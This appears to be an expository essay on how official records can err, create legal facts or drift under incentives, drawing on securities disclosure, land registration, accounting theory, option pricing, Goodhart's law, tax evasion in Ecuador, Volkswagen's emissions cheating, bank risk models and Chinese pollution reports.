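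In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), Holmstrom describes moving from models of pay for performance to broader ones in which employees have several tasks. The broader models are relevant to regulation because a plant manager judged partly on tidiness may sweep the yard when he should be checking the valves.

### What company filings are for

How good a record has to be depends on its purpose, and people can disagree about the purpose of the same record. Most sellers only have to avoid making false claims, but a company that sells shares to the public also has to publish a good deal about itself. The usual economic justification is that this makes share prices more accurate, because traders can gather information more cheaply when companies publish it. The legal scholar Paul Mahoney argues in *Mandatory Disclosure as a Solution to Agency Problems* (1995) that the requirement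 arose for a narrower reason, to stop the people who set up and run companies from taking investors' money for themselves.

His main evidence is the behaviour of company promoters in nineteenth-century England. A promoter would find a business, form a company to buy it, choose the company's first directors and sell shares to raise the money. Often the promoter secretly owned the business, so the directors he had chosen were buying it from him.

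A promoter might hide his profit by passing the business through a series of sales to associates at rising prices before the company bought it, a practice known as "loading". If he bought a mine for £10,000, the last associate nominally paid £29,000, and the company paid £30,000, the prospectus could truthfully state that the seller had recently paid £29,000. Promoters' fees, which sometimes took half of the capital raised, could be hidden in a similar way. The seller of the business paid them, so the prospectus could truthfully state that the company paid none.

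Courts responded by requiring promoters to disclose their own interest in the deal, as agents already had to when they sold their own property to a client. The Companies Act 1900 made this duty specific by requiring a prospectus to name the sellers of any property the company was buying and give the price, the commissions, the promoters' pay and the directors' interests. Parliament removed a draft clause that would have required disclosure of every material fact known to the directors or promoters behind the share issue.

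The US Securities Act of 1933 borrowed heavily from the English law. By Mahoney's count, nearly half of the 32 items on its list overlap with the English list, and only one requires a description of the company's business. A second Act in 1934 added a requirement for regular reports, including on managers' pay and dealings with the company.

The two purposes call for different kinds of truth, as this summary of Mahoney's argument shows.

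| | If filings should make prices accurate | If filings should expose self-dealing |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Anything that would affect the share price | Insiders' pay and their dealings with the company |
| Value of assets | What they are worth now | What the company paid for them |
| Managers' forecasts | Required, because prices already reflect the past | Left to the company and its investors |

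In Mahoney's example, a promoter buys a factory for $10,000 and transfers it to a new company for 15,000 shares with a face value of $1 each. The company's accounts then show the factory at $15,000, and he sells half of his shares to the public for $7,500. An investor who wants to know what the shares are worth needs a good estimate of the factory's present value, which might be $15,000 if the promoter spotted a bargain. An estimate that is off by a tenth could still be useful. An investor who suspects the promoter needs the exact price he paid, $10,000, taken from the original purchase. The loaded prospectus for the mine would be no use to this investor, even though every word of it was true.

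The two kinds of disclosure also differ in timing. Information meant to guide prices has to come early, and Mahoney cites evidence that traders could not profit from official reports because prices already reflected their contents. But faster reporting would give lawyers and accountants less time to catch mistakes. A report of self-dealing stays useful longer, though shareholders are more likely to recover the money if they learn of the self-dealing before the promoter has spent it.

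Mahoney's history is open to dispute. The committee behind the English bill said the ideal prospectus would disclose everything that could reasonably influence an investor of average prudence. The historian Joel Seligman thinks the American list is closer to the New York Stock Exchange's requirements, which covered companies' operations, than to the English list. Mahoney replies that Congress left out most of the exchange's questions about operations.

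Mahoney also concedes that his theory doesn't explain the rules as they stood in 1995. By then the Securities and Exchange Commission, which administers both Acts, had expanded the single item on the company's business into six pages of requirements. He considers this a mistake, since information about a business is costly to gather, differs from firm to firm, and often reaches traders through suppliers, banks and employees anyway. This argument is less convincing for facts that only managers know. Mahoney answers that the rules didn't require companies to disclose those facts either, and that a mining company could find a large body of ore without having to mention it in its filings.

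### Bright lines

Lawmakers base some laws on a proxy, accepting in advance that it will give the wrong result for some individuals. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, defines a *rule*, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, as a law that attaches a definite result to one or more triggering facts. The alternative is a *standard*, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by timing, since lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a standard gets its content only afterwards.

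A rule with a sharp cut-off, often called a bright line, can produce errors even when the record is accurate. A speed camera may correctly measure 68 miles per hour, and a birth certificate may correctly show that someone is 17, but speed is only a proxy for danger and age is only a proxy for maturity. A speed limit can therefore lead to a fine for a careful driver doing 68 on an empty road but not for a bad driver doing 64 in fog.

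Predictability can be worth these errors. A driver can obey a speed limit by looking at a dial, but under a duty of reasonable care she must guess what a court will think. The police need only prove her speed, which leaves them less room to favour their friends. Judging each case separately would also produce errors. An examiner who interviewed every 17-year-old about their maturity would pass some reckless ones and turn away some sensible ones, at much greater expense. Similar reasoning supports laws that impose duties on AI developers once training passes a set amount of computing. The argument is weaker where cases are few and the stakes are high, since a regulator with a dozen nuclear reactors to license can examine each one.

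Bright lines also determine who is harmed by their errors. The sensible 17-year-old loses a freedom, and an immature 18-year-old who drives puts other road users at risk. Of the total cost of 68 in the chemical example, 18 falls on safe firms and 50 on the neighbours of the one dangerous firm the proxy missed. The safe firms with old tanks will pay again every year until they replace the tanks.

One remedy is to let flagged firms prove they are safe. If a reliable test costs 0.3, the 18 safe firms will spend 5.4 on tests to avoid restrictions that would cost them 18. The total then falls from 68 to 55.4. The neighbours of the missed firm are no better off, because that firm has no reason to take the test.

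### Someone has to know the error rates

Critics can reply that this view still depends on accurate knowledge. The regulator could work out that the proxy was worth using only because it knew that the proxy catches 9 of 10 dangerous firms and wrongly flags 18 of 90 safe ones. Holmstrom's main model similarly assumes that the owner and the repairman agree on how likely each result is at each level of effort.

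How accurate the error rates have to be depends on the decision. If missing a dangerous firm costs 50, the number of safe firms flagged could rise from 18 to 39 and following the proxy would still be better than restricting every firm. But if the proxy caught only 8 dangerous firms instead of 9, following it would cost 18 + 100 = 118, more than the 90 it costs to restrict every firm. If missing a dangerous firm costs only 20, the proxy could miss three of them and still be worth using, at a total cost of 78.

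So when a missed danger counts as a loss of 50, the regulator needs to be accurate about misses but can tolerate large errors about false alarms. Misses are harder to see, though, because a safe firm will complain if it is flagged, while an unflagged dangerous firm looks like the 72 safe ones around it until something goes wrong.

The best reply is that the regulator needs to know only the rates, which it can estimate by thoroughly examining a random sample of unflagged firms. In a large industry with the same proportions, about 1.4 per cent of unflagged firms are dangerous if the proxy catches nine dangerous firms in ten, and about 2.7 per cent if it catches eight. Restricting the unflagged firms becomes worthwhile when just under 2 per cent of them are dangerous. A sample of 100 could easily include one, two or three dangerous firms in either case, so it would not show which rate is correct.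 A sample of 1,000 would include about 14 in the first case and 27 in the second, which is usually enough to tell them apart.

This answers much of the objection, but the examiners must be right about the firms in the sample, and they must repeat the sampling as tanks age and firms change. Sampling also can't determine how much weight to give a missed danger. If the firms set that weight at 30 and the neighbours set it at 80, they can agree on every number in the record and still want different policies, because at 30 the regulator should follow the flags and at 80 it should restrict everyone.

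## The view that official records make the facts they state

To count misses and false alarms, a regulator has to assume that each firm was already dangerous or safe before anyone recorded it as such. But many official records, called *constitutive records*, create the legal fact they state. An angler is allowed to fish because an official granted a licence, and a couple is divorced because a judge pronounced the divorce. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether such records were accurate when officials made them.

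### Reports, instructions and declarations

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list but the man buys margarine, he has to correct his purchase. If the detective writes "butter" when the man buys margarine, the detective has to correct his notes. Philosophers call this a difference in *direction of fit*. The detective's notes have to fit the world, while the shopper has to make the world fit his list. A tax return is like the detective's notes. A limit on emissions is like the shopping list, because a factory that exceeds the limit breaks the rule but doesn't make it false.

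John Searle, another philosopher, added *declarations*, which have both directions of fit. When the chair of a meeting declares it closed, the words close the meeting and also correctly describe it as closed. J. L. Austin had discussed such utterances in a 1956 BBC talk. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* starts from that talk. Austin held that someone who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, not reporting on a marriage, and so says nothing true or false. Searle held that a declaration is true, but only because making it brings about the fact it states.

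A declaration can still fail to make the fact it states. A marriage, for example, requires both partners to be free to marry and an authorised person to conduct the ceremony. An inspector therefore checks a constitutive record by asking who made it and whether they had the power to, instead of comparing it with an earlier fact. In the notation of the first section, a tax return r can differ from the shop's actual sales h(x) because the sales happened before anyone filled in the return, but if the law makes whoever is on the register the owner, the registered owner is always the legal owner.

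### A forged mortgage

Under traditional English land law, sellers can pass on only what they own. Buyers therefore have to read the earlier deeds, and a single forgery from decades ago can leave them with nothing. The Torrens system, which began in South Australia in the 1850s and reached New Zealand in 1870, replaces this search with a government register, and people become owners when the registrar records them as owners.

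The Privy Council, the London court that then heard final appeals from New Zealand, tested how far this view goes in *Frazer v Walker* (1967). Alan and Flora Frazer owned a farm in a suburb of Auckland, on which they still owed £1,732. In 1961 Flora arranged to borrow £3,000 from a couple named Radomski, with the farm as security. She signed the mortgage and forged Alan's signature, and a clerk at her solicitors' office witnessed both signatures. The Radomskis' solicitors registered the mortgage that July. Flora failed to repay the loan, so in October 1962 the Radomskis auctioned the farm to Douglas Walker, who registered his purchase the next month.

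France-Hudson writes in *Mr Frazer versus Mr Walker* that Alan apparently knew nothing of this until a bailiff arrived with a warrant for possession. Alan asked the courts to cancel the entries and restore the couple as owners, but he conceded that the Radomskis and Walker had acted in good faith.

He lost. The Privy Council held that registration had given the Radomskis a valid mortgage despite the forgery, so they had been entitled to sell the farm and Alan couldn't recover it from Walker. Lawyers call this protection *indefeasibility*. It does not cover registered owners who commit fraud themselves or through an agent, and people can still sue an owner on personal grounds, such as a broken contract.

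The judges could choose between two versions of the rule. Under *immediate* indefeasibility, which they adopted, even someone who relied on the forged document is safe once it is registered. Under *deferred* indefeasibility, Alan could have had the mortgage removed if he had found out before the auction. After the auction, he would probably still have lost to Walker, who had not relied directly on the forged document.

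In *Breskvar v Wall* (1971), Australia's High Court followed that decision and held that registration passed ownership even to a party to a fraud under a void transfer. The cheated owner had a right to have the transfer set aside against the fraudster, who was the legal owner until that happened.

Registration cannot create some things, such as a person to own the land. In 1891 the Privy Council dealt with land registered to "Cameron", who did not exist. A case note on *Breskvar v. Wall* explains that the judges restored the true owner's title free of the mortgage in Cameron's name, because a non-existent person could not have signed one.

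### Who pays for the certainty

The register lets buyers and lenders rely on the current entry without investigating how each earlier owner acquired the land. France-Hudson describes the choice in the Frazer case as one of "transactional certainty" over "individual justice". The forgery added only about £1,270 to what the couple already owed on the farm, but it led to Alan Frazer losing the whole property.

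Registers of this kind usually come with a compensation scheme, paid for by fees or by the government. Suppose a country has 10,000 land sales a year, and one forgery a year costs an innocent owner £300,000. A fee of £30 on each sale would compensate the victim in full. If every buyer instead spent £500 on searching old deeds, the total would be £5 million. Compensation makes it easier to defend the rule that the register decides who owns the land, but it cannot replace a farm that someone wanted to keep. Someone also has to estimate what the land was worth, and that estimate can be wrong even though, under the rule, the entry for the owner cannot be.

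New Zealand tried to soften the rule in its Land Transfer Act 2017. A court may now return land to its former owner if it would be "manifestly unjust" for the new owner to keep it. Forgery alone is not enough, and the court must refuse if money would properly address the injustice. The former owner must apply within six months of learning of the loss. An innocent owner who loses land under such an order can claim its value from the government.

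France-Hudson thinks Walker would probably still win today, because the forged document was the mortgage and Walker became the owner through a separate, genuine transfer. But he would have to argue several points of law, and if he lost, the compensation would not cover his legal costs. France-Hudson reported in 2025 that courts had used the new power to correct the register only once, to undo a registrar's own mistake. The Act may therefore have made ownership less certain for people like Walker without helping people like Frazer much.

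### Accounts and maps

A land registrar has legal power to create the fact recorded. Accountants have no such power, but Ruth Hines disputed the premise of faithful representation, that economic facts exist before the accounts that report them. She gave her thesis in the subtitle of *Financial accounting: In communicating reality, we construct reality* (Hines 1988).

Whether a company makes a profit can depend on where accounting rules draw its boundaries. Suppose a factory earns 100 from its goods, spends 90 on making them and does 15 worth of damage to a river, for which it never has to pay. It made a profit of 10 if the rules count only its own spending, and a loss of 5 if they also count the damage to the river. Inspecting the factory or the river will not show which rule is correct. Yet investors who see a profit may pay for a second factory, while those who see a loss may close the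 first, so the accounts can change the business they describe. Hines (1989), in *The Sociopolitical Paradigm in Financial Accounting Research*, adds that people overlook accounting's part in this as long as they assume it communicates a reality that exists independently of it.

David Solomons, a professor of accounting, compared accounting with map-making. People judge a map by how well it represents the land, and travellers decide for themselves where to go. In *Accounting and Social Change*, Solomons (1991) argues that accountants should likewise provide neutral information and let others determine its social and economic effects. He was answering Tony Tinker, who saw accounting as an active influence on economic exchanges.

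Accountants choose what to include, as mapmakers do. The maker of a road map can leave out the types of rock but isn't entitled to draw a bridge where there is none. An accountant who inflated a company's profit to save its workers' jobs might do some good the first time. After that, lenders would have reason to distrust every set of accounts, including those of healthy companies that needed a loan.

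Hines has the better case on the choice of what to measure (the function h in the first section's notation) and on the effects of publishing the result, but Solomons is stronger on deliberate distortion, d. Once the rules leave out the river, a reported profit of 10 is correct and a reported profit of 20 is false, and Hines's argument does not make the 20 acceptable. The critics sometimes need this distinction too, since they can call reports inaccurate only if there is some truth apart from the reports. Emad (2018), for example, describes how the accounting theorist Norman Macintosh calls financial reports inaccurate while treating accounting language as a tool for building the "truth".

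The map comparison is weakest on the effects of publication, because a company can lose its loan when it publishes its accounts, whereas printing a map doesn't move the coastline.

### A formula that changed prices

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied this feedback in detail in the pricing of stock options. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price on or before a set date. Economists had long struggled to work out what an option should cost, until Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton found a formula in the early 1970s.

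Their central idea works even in a very small example. Suppose a share costs 100 today and will be worth either 110 or 90 next month, and traders can borrow without interest. An option to buy the share for 100 next month will then be worth 10 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. A trader can produce the same results without the option:

1. She borrows 45, adds 5 of her own and buys half a share for 50.
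2. If the share rises, her half is worth 55, and she has 10 left after repaying the loan.
3. If the share falls, her half is worth 45, and she has nothing left after repaying the loan.

The half share and the loan cost her 5 and pay exactly what the option pays, so the option should also cost 5. The actual formula extends this reasoning to share prices that change from moment to moment.

When the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973, option prices were 30 to 40 per cent above those the formula gave. Mathew Gladstein, one of the first traders to use it, told MacKenzie and Bamford that he had phoned Scholes in a panic to say the model was a joke. Scholes and Merton checked it and convinced him that the market was wrong. In the small example, a price 35 per cent too high would be 6.75. A trader could sell the option for that, spend 5 on the matching half share and keep 1.75 whatever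 happened. Each such sale would push the option's price down towards 5.

Black sold traders printed sheets of the formula's prices. MacKenzie's *An Equation and Its Worlds* (2003) reports that by the late 1970s the gaps between these prices and Chicago prices had become economically insignificant. The formula also helped to make one of its assumptions true. It assumed that traders could borrow the whole cost of their shares, which US rules prohibited. Regulators then exempted the exchange's professional dealers, provided their shareholdings stayed close to the amounts calculated from the formula. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo conclude in *Constructing a market, performing theory* (2003) that the theory succeeded because markets changed to fit it, not because it had described existing price patterns.

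Mixon (2009), in *Option Markets Implied Volatility*, gives the formula a smaller role. He finds that some aspects of pricing did not shift when trading boomed after 1973, and concludes that the formula refined what traders were already doing. MacKenzie accepts that other causes contributed and that nobody can fully separate them.

Even if MacKenzie is right, the formula affected prices only through what traders did with it, so it did not work like a land register. MacKenzie and Bamford stress that traders who use a model are not like a medieval monarch who makes a man an outlaw by calling him one. MacKenzie (2006), in *An Engine, Not a Camera*, points out that a formula with an algebra mistake that doubled its answers could not have lasted, however many people believed it. In the small example, it would have priced the option at 10. Anyone could have sold options at that price and matched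 their payoffs for 5, until the buyers noticed the mistake or ran out of money.

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by 22.6 per cent. Many large investors were using "portfolio insurance", a strategy based on option theory that required them to sell more as prices fell. Their selling probably made the crash worse, though it is hard to establish by how much. The theory's formula for pricing options treats such falls as extremely unlikely. After the crash, traders charged more than the formula implied for options that protected against a large fall, and the theory became what MacKenzie (2006) calls "less true". He uses the term *counterperformativity* for cases in which using a model makes the world less like the model.

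### Sex as a legal category

Authorities that each have the power to create a fact sometimes create different ones. The political scientist Paisley Currah examines one such case in *Sex Is as Sex Does* (2022), the classification of people as male or female in US law. He asks what each agency uses the classification for, and concludes that a person's legal sex is whatever an authority backed by the force of law says it is in that context.

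Currah's evidence is that the rules for classifying sex conflict. Before the US Supreme Court established a right to same-sex marriage in 2015, some transgender people had officially changed the sex on their driving licences but still could not marry as members of that sex. The licence was used to identify them, while the marriage rules controlled who could form a family and pass on property. For Currah, the two classifications differed because they had different purposes, so the conflict did not mean that either was wrong.

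If Currah is right, cross-checking has another limit. When a buyer's and a seller's records of the same sale differ, the mismatch points to a mistake or a lie, because both describe one event. But two agencies may classify the same person differently only because they apply different rules. Currah's account, however, covers only legal status. A doctor deciding whether a patient needs cervical screening must know facts about the patient's body that the sex listed on a driving licence doesn't establish.

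### Who owns the house and whether it floods

A simple test can sort the two kinds of fact. If the responsible official changed the entry, with full authority and by the proper procedure, and nothing else changed, would the fact it states be different before anyone reacted?

Official records can create legal facts but not physical ones. A registrar can give a house a new owner by changing the register, but an official who changes the house's recorded flood risk from high to low doesn't make it less likely to flood. If the house is in an official flood zone where owners must buy insurance, redrawing the zone to exclude it would immediately end that duty without reducing the risk of flooding. Similarly, the EU's legal presumption that AI models trained with enough computing power pose a systemic risk can impose duties on a developer without making its model any more dangerous.

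The words "before anyone had reacted" exclude cases like option prices. If Black had printed a different price on his sheets, options would have been worth the same until traders acted on the new figure. Without those words, every influential rumour would pass the test for a constitutive record.

### Whether a company is solvent

Solvency combines both kinds of fact. Lawyers commonly ask whether a company can pay its debts when they fall due, and whether its assets are worth more than it owes. Suppose a company has 30 in cash and a warehouse it values at 100. It owes 120, including a bank loan of 90 due in June. On paper, its assets exceed its debts by 10, but it can't repay the loan in June, so it needs the bank to renew it.

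| Question | Could an authorised change to a record settle it overnight? |
|---|---|
| Is the company in court insolvency proceedings? | Yes. A court order can start or end them. |
| Must its accounts include a possible clean-up bill as a debt? | Yes. Whoever sets the accounting rules can decide this. |
| Will it actually have to pay for a clean-up? | No, unless the record is itself a binding order to pay. |
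| Would a buyer pay 100 for the warehouse? | No. |
| Will the bank renew the loan? | No, though the bank may react to what it reads. |

Now suppose the company's accountant lowers the estimate for the warehouse to 85. The company's assets then total 115, which is 5 less than it owes. The bank reads the accounts and refuses to renew the loan. The company has to sell the warehouse in a hurry and gets only 70, so it has 100 to pay debts of 120. With a renewed loan, it might have earned enough to cover the shortfall of 5. The accounts showed a shortfall of 5 and helped to cause one of 20, which fits Hines's argument. But if buyers would have paid only 85, leaving the figure at 100 would have hidden the shortfall from the bank without removing it, which supports Solomons.

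Something similar happened on a much larger scale on the night of the 1987 crash. According to MacKenzie, banks refused credit to trading firms because they feared the firms would go bankrupt, and that refusal threatened to bankrupt them. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange had to collect about $2.5 billion from traders who had lost money, and towards morning it was still $400 million short. Three minutes before trading was due to start, the chairman of the exchange's bank agreed to cover the gap. His agreement created the credit and allowed the exchange to open on time, but it did not give the traders who owed the $400 million the means to pay.

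## The view that records drift away from what they stand for

A company that needs its bank to renew a loan has a reason to keep its warehouse in the accounts at 100, even if a buyer would pay less. The most pessimistic view of official records generalises from cases like this. It holds that once money, permission or praise depends on a record, people start to manage the record, and it becomes a worse guide to what they do.

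### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, described this problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. The Bank had found a steady relationship in past data between interest rates and the amount of money people held, and hoped to use it to control the growth of money. The relationship broke down in the early 1970s. Goodhart concluded that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

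The American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. His law holds that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was President Nixon's campaign against crime, which pressed police forces to show falling crime rates. Officers in Washington appear to have recorded some thefts at just under $50 to keep them out of the figures for serious crime. In another example, a firm whose pay depended on pupils' test scores taught the pupils the answers to particular questions.

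Goodhart's law is about a relationship between two quantities, and it can hold even if nobody lies. Campbell's law also covers damage to the activity itself, such as the pupils' education. Both laws describe tendencies, but the version most people know, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, leaves out that qualification and says that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. A regulator can often still use a record that gets somewhat worse. In the earlier example of the chemical tanks, flags that were wrong two times out of three were still worth following.

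### Selection, effort and falsification

Critics of targets often conflate three mechanisms that have different remedies. The equation in the first section, r = h(x) + e + d, helps distinguish them.

*Selection at the extremes* works through e, the unintentional error, and needs no change in anyone's behaviour. Suppose an agency scores chemical plants for safety. The plants' true scores, h(x), average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and measurement error adds a second, independent scatter of the same size. A plant with a recorded score of 80 is probably a good plant that also had good luck. If both scatters follow a bell curve, the best estimate of its true score is

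E[h | r] = m + (r − m) · σₕ²/(σₕ² + σₑ²)

where m is the average and the σ² terms are the variances of the true scores and the errors. Here that gives 50 + 30 × 100/200, or 65. An agency that exempts every plant above 80 from inspection will therefore exempt many that are much less safe than their scores suggest. Faulty questions in an AI benchmark can flatter the top-scoring model in the same way. Measuring the winners again, or marking down extreme scores by the formula, deals with most of the problem.

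*Effort moved to what is measured* changes x, the state. The plant manager who neglects his valves to sweep the yard really does have a tidy yard, so the record of it is correct and more checks on it won't help. The regulator has to measure something else, or attach smaller rewards and penalties to the measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed that an employer may do better with a fixed wage than with a bonus if the bonus can cover only some of the tasks that matter.

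*Falsification* is the deliberate distortion of a record. A police officer who writes $49 for a stolen bicycle worth $80 changes the record without changing the theft. Falsification is the only mechanism that a second, independent record of the same fact can expose.

### The spruce forests of Prussia and Saxony

Scott's best-known case involves hardly any falsification. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony developed scientific forestry. Scott says, admitting a slight exaggeration, that rulers had long reduced their interest in a forest to one number, the yearly revenue from its timber. They had other concerns, such as wood for shipbuilding and fuel, but these affected revenue too.

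Foresters then changed the forest to fit the number. They cleared mixed woodland and planted Norway spruce in evenly spaced rows, so that an official could forecast the harvest by counting trees and measuring trunks. The first crop did well, but in Scott's account the second failed badly because the single-species forest had lost its resilience and pests spread unchecked. A spruce crop takes most of a century to mature, so the foresters who planted the first one did not live to see the second.

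The yearly timber figures could be accurate while the soil and the variety of species, which they left out, got worse. Eventually the timber suffered too, so even for a ruler who cared only about revenue, one year's yield was a poor proxy for the yield over several generations.

By the 1880s, however, foresters in Germany were themselves warning of disease and exhausted soil in single-species plantations. Early in the twentieth century, some forest scientists argued for mixed planting because they expected it to produce more wood. They wanted high yields as much as their predecessors had, but studying the soil led them to a different policy. A regulator can keep a crude target and still notice the damage if somebody keeps examining what the target omits.

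### Checking the checks

Scott also describes the work-to-rule strike, in which workers follow every written procedure and do nothing more. Production almost stops, because any workplace also depends on informal habits that nobody has written down. An inspector who checks only whether workers followed the procedures could therefore find nothing wrong.

Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) makes a similar argument. Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, asked why Britain had begun to audit so many things besides company accounts, including hospitals, teaching, technology and environmental performance, and traced the growth to political demands for accountability. An auditor can't watch every operation or lesson, so the organisation builds an internal system of control, with written aims, procedures and records, and the auditor examines that system. Power called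 this the control of control. A hospital might pass because it has a procedure for reviewing surgical errors and minutes of the review meetings, even if the auditor never learns whether its surgeons make fewer errors.

Organisations then have to make their work auditable. Power described two ways this can go wrong. In the first, a compliance office produces the documents while everyone else carries on as before, so the audit has little connection to the work. In the second, the audit changes the work itself, as when a teacher plans lessons around what an inspector can tick off. A summary of his research held by the REF, the UK's official assessment of university research, describes a similar problem with value-for-money audits, which were meant to examine outcomes but tended to check outputs that were easier to measure. For a job-training scheme, that could mean counting the courses it ran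 without finding out who got a job.

Power wanted to keep audits. In *The Independent*, on the day his earlier pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* appeared, he wrote that public bodies and businesses drift towards fraud and waste without strict outside checks. He objected that Britain had extended one narrow kind of audit too far and let it displace local, face-to-face accountability.

*There is no such thing as an audit society*, though hostile to Power's argument, acknowledges how widely his terms have spread. But in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses three weaknesses that critics found in his book. It concentrated on Britain, it lacked a theory of why audits keep spreading and changing, and it tended to "sample on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases because they show the effect being studied. Someone who collects only audits that went wrong can't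 say how often audits go wrong. The same objection applies to the spruce forests and the Washington police, so the view that records drift needs evidence from studies that could have found the records accurate.

### Ecuador's letters to companies

*Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) compared the tax returns of about 88,500 companies in Ecuador with what customers, banks, card companies and customs had reported about them. In 24 per cent of returns for 2009 and 2010, the company declared less revenue than these third parties had reported. The true share of returns that understated revenue must have been higher, because third parties often don't report cash sales to consumers.

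Until 2011 the tax authority had made almost no systematic use of this information. In 2011 and 2012 it e-mailed nearly 8,000 notices to companies with discrepancies and asked them to correct their old returns. Those returns covered past years, so companies could change what they reported but not how much they had sold. There was no randomly chosen comparison group, but companies almost never amended old returns unprompted, so it is reasonable to attribute the amendments to the e-mails.

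Most companies did nothing.

| Tax year | Companies notified | Told the authority's figure? | Filed an amended return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,136 | No | 19 per cent |
| 2009 | 2,221 | Yes | 11 per cent |
| 2010 | 2,636 | Yes | 16 per cent |

Some e-mails never arrived, and about 7 per cent bounced. The authority could prosecute a company for failing to amend only if an official had delivered the notice by hand, which cost too much to do for thousands of companies. The size of the discrepancy made almost no difference to whether a company replied.

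The companies that did reply paid close attention to what the authority knew. In the later two rounds, more than a third of those amending raised their revenue to exactly the figure in the e-mail. Companies that raised their revenue did so by an average of 93 cents for each dollar of discrepancy, compared with only 36 cents in the first round, when they had to guess what the authority knew. This is hard to reconcile with honest correction, because a company correcting its books would not need the authority's number.

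The companies then raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. Taxable profit therefore rose by less than 4 cents per dollar of discrepancy (0.93 × 0.04). Tax collection would have risen by $193 million if every company in the later two rounds had accepted the authority's figure and changed nothing else, but all the notices together brought in about $2 million.

The study's model helps to explain the offset. Officials chose whom to audit partly by reported profit rate, which is profit as a share of revenue. Suppose a company has revenue of 1,000 and costs of 800, and wants to declare a profit of 20 instead of 200. It could report its true costs and revenue of 820, but a profit rate of 2.4 per cent looks suspicious. If it reports revenue of 100 and costs of 80, the rate is a less suspicious 20 per cent. Consistent with this, Carrillo and colleagues found companies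 that understated their costs, even some that owed tax.

Now the authority writes that customers have reported purchases of 600. Following the averages in the study, the company adds 500 to its reported revenue and 480 to its reported costs, which brings them to 600 and 560 and leaves a profit of 40. Because the true costs are 800, every invoice behind the 560 could be genuine, and an auditor who checked the added costs for forgeries might find none. The declared profit would still be only a fifth of the true one.

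Carrillo and colleagues can't entirely rule out honest mistakes, but several facts make that explanation less likely. More than a quarter of the notified companies had originally declared no revenue at all, which is hard to explain as an oversight. The offset was about the same for small and large discrepancies. And companies most often increased the line "Other Administrative Costs", which is among the hardest to verify.

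### Cars that recognised the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a stranger case, because the official measurements were correct. US regulators tested emissions in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from this pattern and from other signs, such as the steering wheel not moving. It switched on the full pollution controls during the test and turned them down on the road.

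Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the gap by measuring emissions from three diesel cars as they drove around California. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes, so a diesel car could meet it outside the laboratory. Three cars are a tiny sample, but Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed the software in about 11 million vehicles worldwide.

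In the equation's terms, the laboratory's figure had no added distortion, but Volkswagen had arranged for the car to be in a different state whenever anyone measured it. Repeating the test with better instruments would have produced the same reassuring number.

Much of the wider gap in Europe did not require such software. In 2014 the same council compared road measurements of 15 modern diesel cars from several makers and found that their emissions averaged about seven times the European limit. A manufacturer that designs its engine to run cleanly at the gentle speeds of the official test, and pays little attention to steep hills, has shifted its effort toward what the test measures. European regulators responded by adding a test on public roads.

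### Banks that grade their own loans

Banking rules require a bank to fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. The first international rules agreed in Basel set this part at a flat 8 per cent for an ordinary business loan, or 80 on a loan of 1,000. The second set, Basel II, let large banks estimate each borrower's risk with their own models, subject to supervisors' approval. If a model halved the loan's risk weight, the bank needed only 40. The change was meant to match capital to risk more closely, but it also gave banks a financial incentive to rate their borrowers as safe.

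In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig studied the change in Germany using records of individual loans. German banks moved their loan portfolios to the new system in stages, so during the financial crisis some loans were under the models while others were still under the older fixed weights. The banks' model estimates understated actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. A group of loans with a predicted default rate of 1 per cent would therefore have an actual rate of 1.5 to 2 per cent.

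A crisis could have made honest forecasts look too low, but it would not explain the rest of the findings. Loans made under the models defaulted more often than loans under the fixed weights, and banks charged higher interest on them, even though the models assigned them less risk. This suggests that loan officers knew about a risk that the figures sent to the supervisor left out. The fixed weights were cruder, but a bank could not lower them by submitting lower risk estimates.

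### Chinese cities and blue-sky days

Cities in China used to measure and report their own air quality. A day counted as a "blue-sky day" if the pollution index was 100 or lower, and the number of such days affected a city's standing and its officials' evaluations. The weather should produce about as many days at 99 as at 101. If a city reports 45 days a year just under the line and 12 just over it, someone has probably moved some days under the line.

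In *Effortless Perfection* (2014), Ghanem and Zhang applied this test to pollution reports from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. In about half of the cities, reported levels of coarse particles showed a suspicious break at the cut-off. Suspicious reports were more common on days when anything wrong would have been hardest to notice. Officials might also have reduced real pollution on marginal days, for example by closing a factory for the afternoon, though few could control a whole city's pollution to within a point or two. Ghanem and Zhang call the evidence suggestive.

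A second test came when the central government installed automatic monitors that sent readings directly to Beijing. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, found that reported concentrations of coarse particles rose by about 35 per cent as soon as a city's monitors were automated. Automating the monitors would not itself make the air dirtier, so most of the increase must reflect earlier under-reporting. The finding also means that better monitoring can reverse drift.

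### Do audits of controls make accounts more accurate?

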